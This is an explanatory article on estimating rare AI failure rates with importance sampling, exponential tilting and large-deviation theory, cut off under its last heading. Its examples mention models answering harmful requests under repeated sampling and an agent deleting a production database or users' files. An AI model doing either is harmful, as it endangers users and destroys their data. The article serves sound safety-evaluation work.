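# Estimating rare failure rates of AI models with exponentially tilted importance sampling

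## Why does ordinary testing miss rare failures?

An AI model's failure rate is the probability that it does something it should not on a case drawn at random from a stated distribution. Developers usually estimate this rate by running the model on test cases and counting the failures. This works well for a model that fails once in fifty runs, but if it fails once in a billion, almost every test that a developer can practically run will find no failures. A thousand runs without a failure are about equally consistent with a rate of one in a million and a rate of one in a trillion. Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics that deals with outcomes too infrequent to count directly, such as an insurer going bankrupt or a telephone exchange becoming overloaded.

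Importance sampling addresses this problem. The tester draws cases from another distribution, where failures are common, and weights each case so that the average still estimates the original failure rate. The hard part is choosing that distribution. Exponential tilting, one family of choices, multiplies the original probability of each case by the exponential of a score that is meant to rise as the case gets closer to failing.

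### The failure rate and its two sources of chance

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a failure rate in terms of an input distribution, a model, and a yes-or-no property of the model's output. Let f equal 1 when the output has the property and 0 when it does not. The failure rate p is the average of f over the input distribution. Because p depends on all three, a model has no single failure rate. For example, a chatbot's rate of giving out dangerous chemical recipes is very different on prompts from schoolchildren doing homework than on prompts from people trying to extract recipes.

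The property can be fairly loose, so long as a program can check it. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, given the code and a question about bugs, outputs yes. But with a model as the judge, p includes the judge's mistakes. If true failures occur once in a million runs and the judge wrongly flags one run in ten thousand, nearly everything it flags will be a false alarm.

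Chance affects both which input arrives and which output the model produces for it. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software draws one of them, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal one time and a recipe the next. The software can remove the randomness in the output by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0.

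Wu and Hilton switched off the randomness in the model's sampling, so only the inputs were random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead held the prompt fixed and estimated how often the model's sampling leads to the event. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour when the model samples an answer. This quantity connects the two settings, because its average over the input distribution is p.

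The average failure rate p doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another fails one time in a million on every prompt. Both have p = 10⁻⁶. A tester who samples ten million answers to a single prompt would expect about ten failures from the second model and almost certainly none from the first. Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at every step, would normally eliminate the second model's failures but could leave the first model's just as frequent.

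Testing with greedy decoding misses many failures in real models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers per request, even a low false-positive rate could inflate that figure. But Olmo-3-7B's figure was 17.9% with the same judge and number of samples, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of Llama's figure unless the judge misreads Llama's refusals far more often than Olmo's.

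### The error of a plain count

Naive Monte Carlo is the statistician's name for the plain count: draw N cases independently from the original distribution, run the model on each, and report the share that fail. A single run is a lopsided coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, and the variance of such a toss is p(1−p). Averaging N independent tosses divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

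relative error = √((1−p) / (Np))

We divide the error by p because the absolute error can be small even when the method is useless. When p is 10⁻⁹, a program that always printed zero would be off by only 10⁻⁹. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, make the same point about variance. It becomes tiny as the event becomes rare, even when the estimate is worthless, so they use variance relative to the squared probability.

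When p is small, the factor 1−p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures, however small p is. That means roughly 10,000 runs at p = 1%, which can be done in an afternoon, but about 10¹¹ runs at p = 10⁻⁹, a figure that Yang and colleagues also give.

Jones and colleagues estimate that a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026. At a billion uses a day, a model with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would fail about once a day. Measuring that rate would take 10¹¹ runs, equal to a hundred days of that traffic.

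One harmful output a day is only an average. Angell and colleagues work through a smaller case with the same average, in which a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without one. Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on the failure. A rude reply once a day is a nuisance, far less serious than an agent deleting a production database once a day, which is one of the examples Yang and colleagues list.

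A tester who has seen no failures can still say something. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the relevant rule to surgeons, borrowing it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If the risk on each trial is p, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1−p)^N. The largest risk that remains compatible with the clean record, allowing a 5% chance of error, solves

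(1−p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1−p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is close to 3/N, which gives the "rule of three" its name. Eypasch and his colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had recorded a major vascular injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

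If a model completes a benchmark of 1,000 prompts without a failure, the test bounds its failure rate at 0.3%, which still allows three million failures a day at a billion uses a day. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs without a failure, and the result is still only an upper bound. Wu and Hilton observe that when the failure rate is below about one in N, a test of N runs almost always finds zero failures, so it cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. At a billion uses a day, that is the difference between a failure every ten days and one about every 270 million years.

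The rule also assumes that each of the N runs independently draws both a prompt and an answer from the distribution that matters. Someone who samples 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has ten million runs but only 1,000 draws from the input distribution. If a flaw is concentrated on particular prompts, those ten million runs give no better bound than 1,000 runs with one answer per prompt.

Ordinary testing can miss rare failures even when the test prompts are realistic, because deployment involves so many more prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they still face this problem. With a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand. Sometimes unrealistic test prompts are also to blame. Wu and Hilton note that inputs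 that hardly ever occur in training can become common in deployment, particularly when an adversary chooses them.

### Reweighting

Red-teamers, who deliberately search for prompts that break a model, routinely find ones that no random sample of reasonable size would contain. On its own, a failure found this way proves little more than that p is greater than zero. Yang and colleagues distinguish their work from the search for jailbreaks because an input that elicits a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. The prompt might account for half of all failures in deployment or for a millionth of them. To estimate p from such a search, the tester has to know how much more likely each case was under the search than in ordinary use.

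Importance sampling is the bookkeeping for this. Let P(x) be the probability of case x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, the distribution from which the tester actually draws. A case can be a prompt, or an output for a fixed prompt, or the two together; the algebra is the same. Then

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The second equality comes from multiplying and dividing by Q(x). The expression on the right is an average over cases drawn from the proposal Q, in which each failing case counts for its importance weight, P(x)/Q(x). To estimate this average, the tester draws N cases from Q, records the weight for each case that fails and zero for each that doesn't, and takes the mean. If the proposal makes a failing prompt 10,000 times as likely as it is under P, each appearance of that prompt counts for one ten-thousandth of a failure.

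By the identity, each recorded number has expected value p, and so does their mean, which makes the mean an unbiased estimate of p. It stays unbiased even under a poor proposal, provided that Q gives some probability to every failing case that can occur under P. This requirement is called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce a certain failing prompt, weighting can't correct for the omission, and the estimate is too low on average by that prompt's contribution to p. Angell and colleagues state a stricter version, in which the proposal must be able to produce every output that the target model can produce. Choi and Glynn, and Yang and colleagues, require this only for failing cases, which is enough because all other cases contribute zero.

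The best possible proposal is easy to write down:

Q*(x) = P(x) f(x) / p

The ideal sampling distribution, Q*, is the original distribution P conditioned on failure. Every case drawn from Q* fails and has weight P(x)/Q*(x) = p, the failure rate. Each draw therefore gives the right answer, and the variance is zero. No unbiased method can do better. Choi and Glynn note that the second moment of an unbiased estimator (the average of its square) can never fall below p², and this estimator's second moment is exactly p².

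Computing those weights requires dividing by p, the failure rate we are trying to estimate. We can sample from Q* without knowing p by running the original model and keeping only the failures, but each failure then takes about 1/p runs, the large number that importance sampling was supposed to avoid. Q* is still useful as a target. A good proposal makes failures much more likely and raises all their probabilities by about the same factor, so their relative proportions stay about the same.

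### Scarce failures and uneven coverage

Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance sampling estimate into a part for each half of that target. Let r be the share of draws from the proposal that fail. Let χ² (chi-square) measure how unevenly the proposal covers the failing cases: it is the average, over failing draws, of the squared difference between 1 and the ratio P(x | failure)/Q(x | failure). It is zero when the proposal keeps the original proportions among failures, and it grows very large when some failing cases get much less than their due. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes this divergence as one that arises naturally from the theory. The relative variance of a single draw is

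(1−r)/r + χ²/r

and the relative error after N draws is the square root of that sum divided by N.

The weight of a failing case equals p/r times the ratio P(x | failure)/Q(x | failure). Squaring this weight, averaging over the failing draws, and multiplying by r, the probability that a draw fails, gives a second moment of (p²/r)(1 + χ²). Subtracting p² gives the variance, and dividing the variance by p² gives (1 + χ²)/r − 1, which equals the sum above. For naive Monte Carlo, r = p and χ² = 0, so the formula reduces to (1−p)/p, which matches the earlier result for a plain count.

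Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a user's files in one session in a million. A fifth of these failures come from an odd command in the prompt, which a tester can find fairly easily. The other four-fifths come from a long and confusing conversation, which is harder to find. The command failures therefore have probability 2×10⁻⁷ and the conversation failures 8×10⁻⁷, for a total of p = 10⁻⁶. Assume also that each proposal keeps the original relative probabilities of sessions within each type of failure.

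| Proposal | Share of draws that fail, r | Command / conversation split among failures | (1−r)/r | χ²/r | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.000001 | 20% / 80% | 999,999 | 0 | 100 million |
| Mild, in proportion | 0.01 | 20% / 80% | 99 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Strong, in proportion | 0.5 | 20% / 80% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Strong, somewhat uneven | 0.5 | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 172 |
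| Strong, lopsided | 0.5 | 99.9% / 0.1% | 1 | 1,278 | 128,000 |

Making failures common cuts the number of draws needed from 100 million to 100. Moderate unevenness in the proposal adds relatively few draws. Under the lopsided proposal, half of all draws fail, fifty times the share under the mild one, yet the tester needs about thirteen times as many draws. A tester who pushes the model towards failure by whatever route is easiest can easily end up with a lopsided proposal like the one in the last row.

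The last row is also worse than its number of draws suggests, because the tester would probably not notice that the estimate is wrong. In a run of 100 draws from the lopsided proposal, about fifty will fail, and there is a 95% chance that all of them are command failures. Each has a weight of about 4×10⁻⁷, so the estimate is about 2×10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true rate. Because the weights are all alike, the tester would calculate a relative error of only about 10% from the spread of the recorded numbers. Most of the remaining runs contain a single conversation failure with a weight of 1.6×10⁻³, which raises the estimate to about sixteen times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many runs is 10⁻⁶, but hardly any individual run comes near that value.

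Choi and Glynn warn of this pattern, in which the sampler collects many failures of moderate weight but has not yet reached the region where most failures lie under the original distribution. The estimate is then far too low, even though the sample variance looks reassuring. Computing χ² from the same draws offers little protection because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the proposal hardly ever produces the cases that contribute most to χ².

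## What does large-deviation theory say about the cost of naive sampling?

Naive Monte Carlo needs about 100/p draws to estimate a rare event's probability p with 10% relative error. Large-deviation theory describes how fast p shrinks when the event is rare because many independent random quantities would all have to deviate in the same direction. It also leads to a good proposal distribution for importance sampling in those problems, which is where exponential tilting comes from.

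We can check the theory on a small example whose failure rate can be calculated exactly. Each sample consists of 25 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it counts as a failure if the average is 1 or more. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, so the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of failure is p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 3.5 × 10⁸ samples to estimate p with a relative error of 10%.

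### Cramér's theorem

Harald Cramér published the first theorem of this kind in 1938, in a French paper that Hugo Touchette translated in 2018 as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*. Cramér worked on insurance, where insurers care about the total of many claims. By the central limit theorem, this total is approximately normal. Cramér wanted to know how inaccurate that approximation is for the very large totals that worry insurers.

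The normal approximation can be far off. Suppose we replace each of the 25 normal numbers with a fair coin worth +1 or −1, which has the same mean and standard deviation. The average reaches 1 only if all 25 coins land on +1, which has probability 2⁻²⁵, or 2.98 × 10⁻⁸. The normal approximation gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, nearly ten times too much, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of coins. The probability of a very large average therefore depends on the whole distribution of the terms, not just on their mean and variance.

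The log moment generating function supplies the missing information. For a single term X it is

Λ(θ) = ln E[exp(θX)]

where E stands for the expected value and θ is any real number. Let S be the sum of n independent terms, and let a be a threshold for their average that lies above the mean. For any θ ≥ 0, the quantity exp(θ(S − na)) is at least 1 when S ≥ na, and it is positive otherwise. Its expected value therefore can't be smaller than the probability that S ≥ na. Because the terms are independent, the expected value is a product of n equal factors, which gives

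P(S/n ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n[θa − Λ(θ)])

This bound holds for every θ ≥ 0, so we can pick the θ that makes the bracket largest. The result is the rate function:

I(a) = the largest value of θa − Λ(θ) over all θ

Mathematicians call the rate function the Legendre transform of the log moment generating function. For a standard normal term, Λ(θ) = θ²/2, so the bracket θa − θ²/2 is largest at θ = a, where it equals a²/2. In the example a = 1, so I = 0.5 and nI = 12.5, and the bound on p is exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

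So far this is only an upper bound. Cramér's theorem states that no bound with a faster exponential rate is possible:

−(1/n) ln P(S/n ≥ a) → I(a) as n → ∞

The chance that an average of n independent terms exceeds *a* shrinks like exp(−nI). The theorem needs Λ(θ) to be finite for some θ above zero, which Cramér assumed in his Condition A. Some distributions have tails too heavy to meet this condition, and a single enormous term can then push the whole sum over the threshold. Blanchet and Lam, in *Rare-Event Simulation for Markov-Modulated Heavy-Tailed Random Walks*, point out that the usual rate-function approach fails in such cases.

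If p shrinks like exp(−nI), then the number of draws naive sampling needs, 100/p, grows like exp(nI). *A basic introduction to large deviations* (Touchette, 2011) gives the same growth rate for the draws needed to see the event just once. In the normal example, each extra term multiplies the number of draws by roughly e^0.5, or 1.65, so a computer fast enough to make a thousand times as many draws would let a tester handle only about fourteen more terms.

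Sums of independent terms are the simplest case of a large deviation principle. Let Mₙ be any random quantity that depends on n, such as an average or the fraction of time a system spends in some state. In the simplified form that Guyader and Touchette (2020), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, use, Mₙ satisfies the principle with rate function I if, for every well-behaved set B,

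−(1/n) ln P(Mₙ is in B) → the smallest value of I on B

The full definition has separate upper and lower bounds, for closed and open sets, to deal with awkward boundaries. Taking the smallest value of I means that only the least unlikely way of reaching B matters, because every other way is exponentially rarer. In the example B contains all averages of 1 or more, and I(m) = m²/2 is smallest at 1, so this is the most likely point of the failure region. Independence isn't essential. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem, a generalisation of Cramér's, covers Markov chains and other dependent sequences, provided that a suitably scaled version of Λ has a well-behaved limit. (Varadhan's lemma extends the principle from probabilities to expected payoffs.)

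### The exponent and the probability

In the example, exp(−nI) is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the true probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The exponential is thirteen times too large, so a tester could use it as a rough guide to the order of magnitude but shouldn't report it as an estimate of p.

The ratio does not improve as the event becomes rarer, either. With 100 terms, p is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ and exp(−nI) is 1.9 × 10⁻²², which is 25 times too large. This is consistent with Cramér's theorem, which concerns the limit of −(1/n) ln p. That quantity is 0.60 with 25 terms and 0.53 with 100, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows. Touchette explains that large-deviation estimates work on the logarithmic scale, where a probability has the form exp(−nI + o(n)). The term o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n, such as the logarithm of a constant factor or of 1/√n. The limit removes all such terms, even the logarithm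 of a factor of exp(√n), which is already 148 when n = 25.

Cramér's original theorem was sharper than the modern version because it included the leading factor 1/(θσ√(2πn)), where θ is the value that attains the rate function and σ is the standard deviation of a term after tilting by θ. Both equal 1 here, so the factor is 0.080 and the corrected estimate is 2.97 × 10⁻⁷, less than 4% above the true probability. *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* (2012) gives a later version by Bahadur and Rao, in which the remaining relative error shrinks like 1/n.

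The formula is accurate enough to make simulation pointless for a plain sum of independent normal terms. But it needs a known Λ and a failure region as simple as "the average exceeds a", and many problems have neither. Even when an asymptotic approximation is available, Blanchet and Lam warn that it can have a significant error before the limit, and they use simulation to sharpen it. Simulation can also estimate quantities that the formula doesn't give, such as the likely size of an insurer's deficit once it has gone bankrupt.

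### Exponential tilting

The exponential in Cramér's upper bound also defines a proposal. Take the probability density of one term, multiply it by exp(θx), and divide by whatever constant makes the total probability 1 again. That constant is E[exp(θX)] = exp(Λ(θ)), so the tilted density is

(tilted density at x) = (original density at x) · exp(θx − Λ(θ))

A positive θ makes large values of x more likely and small ones less likely. Cramér based his proof on this operation, which actuaries call the Esscher transform after a 1932 paper by Esscher.

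The mean of the tilted distribution is the derivative Λ′(θ), as we can see by differentiating ln E[exp(θX)]. To make failures common, we choose θ so that the tilted mean sits at the threshold:

Λ′(θ) = a

θa − Λ(θ) is largest under this same condition, so the θ that gives the tightest Cramér bound is also the θ that moves the mean to the threshold.

For many familiar distributions, tilting only changes a parameter. Pham (2008) works through several in *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance*. A tilted coin is a coin with a different bias, and a tilted Poisson distribution is another Poisson distribution with its rate multiplied by e^θ. A standard normal variable tilted by θ is a normal variable with mean θ and standard deviation 1. We can therefore sample the example efficiently by drawing each set of 25 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1 instead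 of mean 0. The average of each set then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so half of these sets fail.

Each failing draw counts for its importance weight. Multiplying the ratio of original to tilted density over all n terms gives

weight = exp(−θS + nΛ(θ))

In the example, the weight is exp(12.5 − S), where S is the draw's sum. A draw with a sum of 25, the threshold, has a weight of exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A draw with a sum of 29 has a weight of 6.8 × 10⁻⁸.

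The tilt also gives the lower bound needed to complete Cramér's theorem. Pham's proof uses only averages in a narrow window just above a. Under the tilted distribution, the probability that the average lands in this window tends to one half. Each outcome there has a weight close to exp(−nI), so p can't be much smaller than half of exp(−nI). Halving a probability doesn't change its exponential rate, and the window can be as narrow as we like, so the lower and upper bounds on the rate match.

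A more intuitive reason to expect tilting to work is that, for a single term, it comes close to the ideal proposal Q*, which is the original distribution conditioned on failure. Choi and Glynn refer to the Gibbs conditioning principle: given that a sum of n independent terms falls in a rare region, the individual terms look more and more like draws from an exponentially tilted distribution as n grows. In the normal example, if the average of the 25 numbers is exactly 1, each number is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.96, while the tilted distribution has mean 1 and variance 1. So when the average exceeds the threshold, the usual cause is that all the terms have shifted upwards a little.

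### Logarithmic efficiency

The second moment of any unbiased estimator of p is at least p², and the ideal proposal Q* attains this bound. Since p shrinks like exp(−nI), the second moment of a single draw can't shrink faster than exp(−2nI).

A proposal has logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic efficiency or asymptotic optimality, if it reaches this limit, so that its second moment shrinks at the exponential rate 2I. Naive Monte Carlo records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its second moment is p, which shrinks at rate I, half the best possible rate. According to Guyader and Touchette, if the second moment shrinks at rate R, the number of draws needed for a fixed relative error grows like exp(n(2I − R)), which is exp(nI) for naive sampling. For a logarithmically efficient proposal, the exponent is zero, so the number of draws grows more slowly than any exponential.

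Pham proves in a few lines that the tilt attains this rate. A draw fails only if S ≥ na, and θ is positive, so no failing draw can have a weight above exp(−θna + nΛ(θ)). When θ is chosen to put the tilted mean at a, this bound is exactly exp(−nI). The square of each recorded value is then at most exp(−2nI), and so is the second moment. The second moment also can't shrink faster than exp(−2nI), so its rate is exactly 2I. The argument requires the whole failure region to lie on one side of the threshold. More generally, it requires a dominating point, which is a most likely point of the failure region around which to centre the tilted proposal. A region in several pieces may not have one.

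For the normal example we can calculate the second moment exactly. Let z = a√n be the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, which is 5 here. The second moment under the proposal equals the average of the weight itself over failures in the original distribution, and completing the square gives

second moment = exp(z²) · P(Z > 2z)

where Z is a standard normal variable. With z = 5 this is e²⁵ times the chance of a ten-standard-deviation event, or 5.49 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p², which is 8.22 × 10⁻¹⁴, gives 6.68. The relative variance of one draw is 1 less than that, or 5.68, so a relative error of 10% takes about 570 draws. Naive sampling needs about 600,000 times as many.

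Yang and colleagues' split of the variance accounts for these 570 draws. Half of the tilted draws fail, and the scarcity of failures contributes only 100 draws to the total. The other 470 or so come from uneven coverage. Under the original distribution, failing averages are usually just above the threshold, with a mean of 1.04. Under the tilted proposal their mean is 1.16, so many of the failures it produces contribute very little to p.

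The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer:

| Number of terms, n | True p | exp(−nI) | Naive draws for 10% relative error | Tilted draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 74,000 | 340 |
| 25 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 570 |
| 36 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 690 |
| 100 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |

The number of draws the tilted sampler needs grows roughly in proportion to √n, which is consistent with logarithmic efficiency. For an event with a probability of about one in a billion, it needs fewer than 700 draws.

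These figures depend on tilting by the right amount. Under a normal proposal with mean θ, the number of draws grows like exp(n(θ − a)²/2), so an error in either direction is expensive. With 25 terms and a = 1:

| Mean of each term under the proposal, θ | Share of draws that fail | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 570 |
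| 1.5 | 99.4% | 12,000 |
| 2 | 99.99997% | 120 million |

At θ = 2 practically every draw fails, yet the sampler is almost as bad as naive Monte Carlo, because the draws cluster around an average of 2 and nearly all failures in the original distribution have an average only slightly above 1. Choi and Glynn analysed what happens when the sample is too small for a badly chosen tilt. If the tilt is too weak, the draws include no failures and the estimate is zero, which at least alerts the tester. If the tilt is too strong, the estimate approaches the probability of only the part of the failure region that the draws have reached. At θ = 2, a typical run of 1,000 draws would consist entirely of failures and give an estimate of around 2 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten thousand times too low.

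The large-deviation rule sets θ to 1, which works very well here. The variance for 25 terms is lowest when θ is about 1.02, and using that value instead would save about three draws.

Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, gave the first proof that a tilt could be optimal in this sense, though for a slightly different problem. A statistician adds up observations one at a time and stops when the total leaves an interval. The rare error is to leave through the upper end, b, when the observations drift downwards. Siegmund tilted to the positive θ at which the log moment generating function takes the same value as it does at the true, negative parameter. For normal observations with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, this reverses the drift to +0.5. The weight of a path that ends with total S is then exp(−S), however many steps it took, so no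 path that leaves through the top has a weight above exp(−b). Siegmund proved this choice asymptotically optimal as b goes to infinity, and Blanchet and Lam credit it as the first logarithmically efficient algorithm for rare events. Pham applies the same idea to an insurer's bankruptcy, where b is the insurer's initial reserve.

Methods other than tilting can also achieve logarithmic efficiency. For averages, Guyader and Touchette constructed two efficient proposals that don't have the exponential form. Tilting is popular mainly because it is easy to use when the terms are independent and Λ is known.

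### One event or a sequence of events

All of these guarantees concern a sequence of problems in which p goes to zero, as Choi and Glynn observe of the whole literature. In the normal example, p shrinks as n grows, and in Siegmund's problem it shrinks as the barrier gets higher. A developer testing a released model has only one event, with a fixed model, input distribution and failure rate, and there is no obvious equivalent of n.

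A single event can also belong to many sequences. The event in the example belongs to one in which the number of terms grows and the threshold stays at 1, and to another in which the number of terms stays at 25 and the threshold rises. A limit theorem describes the limiting behavior of each sequence, so it would remain true even if any particular member behaved quite differently.

Logarithmic efficiency also does not account for factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, and for a fixed event these can be responsible for most of the draws needed. Suppose a tester uses the tilted proposal for only one draw in a thousand, chosen at random, and the original distribution for the rest. The second moment is at most a thousand times larger than if every draw used the tilted proposal. A constant factor does not change the exponential rate, so this mixed proposal is also logarithmically efficient,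 but it needs about 670,000 draws instead of 570. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, acknowledges that the criterion leaves out such factors and is weaker than minimising the variance.

For the same reason, the theory provides no error bar for a particular estimate. The figure of 570 draws came from an exact formula for the normal distribution, not from a limit theorem. In practice, the tester has to estimate the variance from the same draws as the failure rate, and often stops when the estimated error looks small enough. Sadowsky points out that this variance estimate has its own sampling error, which depends on the fourth moment of the recorded weights. He proved that, when the failure region has a dominating point, the correct tilt also controls the fourth moment at the exponential scale. In the normal example, the second moment estimated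 from 570 draws has a relative error of only about 14%, so a tester who didn't know the exact answer would still calculate a reasonable error bar.

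## How is the tilt chosen when pricing a rare payoff?

A call option pays the amount by which a share price ends above a set level, called the strike, and pays nothing if the price ends below it. When the strike is far above today's price, almost every simulated price path pays nothing, so naive Monte Carlo has the same problem pricing the option as it has estimating a rare failure rate. But payoffs also vary in size, so a good proposal has to favour outcomes where the probability times the payoff is large, and these are not always the most likely outcomes that pay.

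Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin (1999), in *Asymptotically Optimal Importance Sampling and Stratification for Pricing Path-Dependent Options*, found a systematic way to choose the tilt when the payoff depends on normally distributed random numbers. They tilt the normal distribution by shifting its mean and use Varadhan's lemma to decide how far to shift it.

### Varadhan's lemma

Cramér's theorem gives the exponential rate at which a probability shrinks. Varadhan's lemma does the same for an expectation, where a very unlikely outcome can still matter if its payoff is large enough. The lemma applies to a family of random quantities X_ε, where ε is a small positive number, such as 1/n for the average of n terms.

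In the form that Pham states, the lemma has three conditions. The family must satisfy a large deviation principle with a rate function I whose level sets (the points where I is at most some constant) are compact. The exponent φ must be a continuous function. Finally, for some γ > 1, the quantity ε ln E[exp(γφ(X_ε)/ε)] must stay bounded above as ε shrinks. Then

ε ln E[exp(φ(X_ε)/ε)] → the largest value of φ(x) − I(x)

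The argument uses Laplace's method for approximating integrals. The probability of landing near x is roughly exp(−I(x)/ε), so outcomes near x contribute about exp([φ(x) − I(x)]/ε) to the expectation. If φ(x) − I(x) is 1.0 at one point and 0.9 at another, then at ε = 0.01 the first contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much as the second. As ε shrinks, outcomes near the maximum of φ(x) − I(x) account for nearly all of the expectation.

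Pham's proof makes this precise for a bounded φ by cutting its range into N narrow bands. Within each band φ is nearly constant, so the large deviation principle bounds that band's contribution. The sum of N exponentials grows at the rate of the largest one, and the error from treating φ as constant shrinks to zero as the bands narrow. The lower bound follows from keeping only the outcomes near the best point.

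We can check the lemma with X_ε = √ε·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and φ(x) = x. The rate function is x²/2, and x − x²/2 is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1/2. The exact expectation is exp(1/(2ε)), which agrees. At ε = 0.01 the expectation is e⁵⁰, and nearly all of it comes from values of X_ε around 1, which naive Monte Carlo would practically never draw because they are ten standard deviations from the mean.

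The moment condition rules out exponents that grow too fast. For example, if φ(x) = x²/2, the expectation is infinite for every ε, but the formula would give a growth rate of zero because φ(x) − I(x) is zero everywhere.

### From a payoff to a shift

Take a share that costs 100 today, with a volatility of 20% a year and an interest rate of zero. In the standard Black–Scholes model, its price after one year is

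S = 100 · exp(0.2Z − 0.02)

where Z is standard normal. A call option with a strike of 150 pays G(Z) = S − 150 if this is positive and nothing otherwise. It starts to pay at Z = 2.13, so only 1.7% of draws pay anything. The option's price is the expected payoff, which the Black–Scholes formula puts at 0.192. Nobody needs a simulation for this option, but the exact answer lets us check the method.

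As in the earlier normal example, the tilt moves the mean of Z to μ, and each draw has weight exp(−μZ + μ²/2). If the payoff depends on prices at m dates, Z is a vector of m independent normal numbers and μ is a vector of m shifts. The weight is then exp(−μ·Z + |μ|²/2), where μ·Z is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |μ|² is the sum of the squared shifts. This tilt is a change of drift, because it moves the average path of the share price without changing the noise around it.

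When payoffs vary in size, the ideal proposal Q* has a density proportional to the original density times the payoff. Q* is as impractical here as it was for failure rates, so *Gaussian Importance Sampling & Stratification* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin, 1998) considers only shifted normal distributions and centers the proposal where the original density times the payoff is largest.

Large-deviation theory gives a further reason for this choice. Write the payoff as G(z) = exp(F(z)), with F(z) = −∞ wherever the option pays nothing. The second moment of a single weighted draw is

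M(μ) = E[exp(2F(Z) − μ·Z + |μ|²/2)]

where the expectation is under the original distribution. We want the μ that makes M(μ) smallest, but for most payoffs M has no formula. Glasserman and his colleagues therefore embed the problem in a small-noise family, as Pham explains. They replace Z with √ε·Z, raise the payoff to the power 1/ε, and scale the shift to μ/√ε. The quantity to estimate becomes

v_ε = E[exp(F(√ε·Z)/ε)]

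At ε = 1 this is the original price. The other values of ε do not correspond to options that any bank sells, and we include them only so that we can take a limit.

With X_ε = √ε·Z, the second moment in this family is the expectation of exp([2F(X_ε) − μ·X_ε + |μ|²/2]/ε), which has the form that Varadhan's lemma requires. The rate function is |z|²/2, so

ε ln M_ε(μ) → the largest value over z of 2F(z) − μ·z + |μ|²/2 − |z|²/2

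The moment condition holds if F(z) ≤ c₁ + c₂|z|² for some constants c₁ and c₂, with c₂ < 1/4. The bound on c₂ is 1/4 because the second moment contains 2F, which has to grow more slowly than the |z|²/2 in the rate function. A call option meets the condition because the logarithm of its payoff grows only linearly in z.

The best μ is the one for which this largest value is as small as possible. Suppose we may swap the order, so that we minimise over μ first and maximise over z afterwards. For a fixed z, the terms −μ·z + |μ|²/2 are smallest at μ = z, where they equal −|z|²/2. What remains is twice the largest value of

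F(z) − |z|²/2

and the μ to use is the z that attains it. Up to a constant, this expression is the logarithm of payoff times density, so the calculation arrives at the peak that the 1998 paper uses. Glasserman and colleagues call the corresponding price path the "most important path".

### When the shift is optimal

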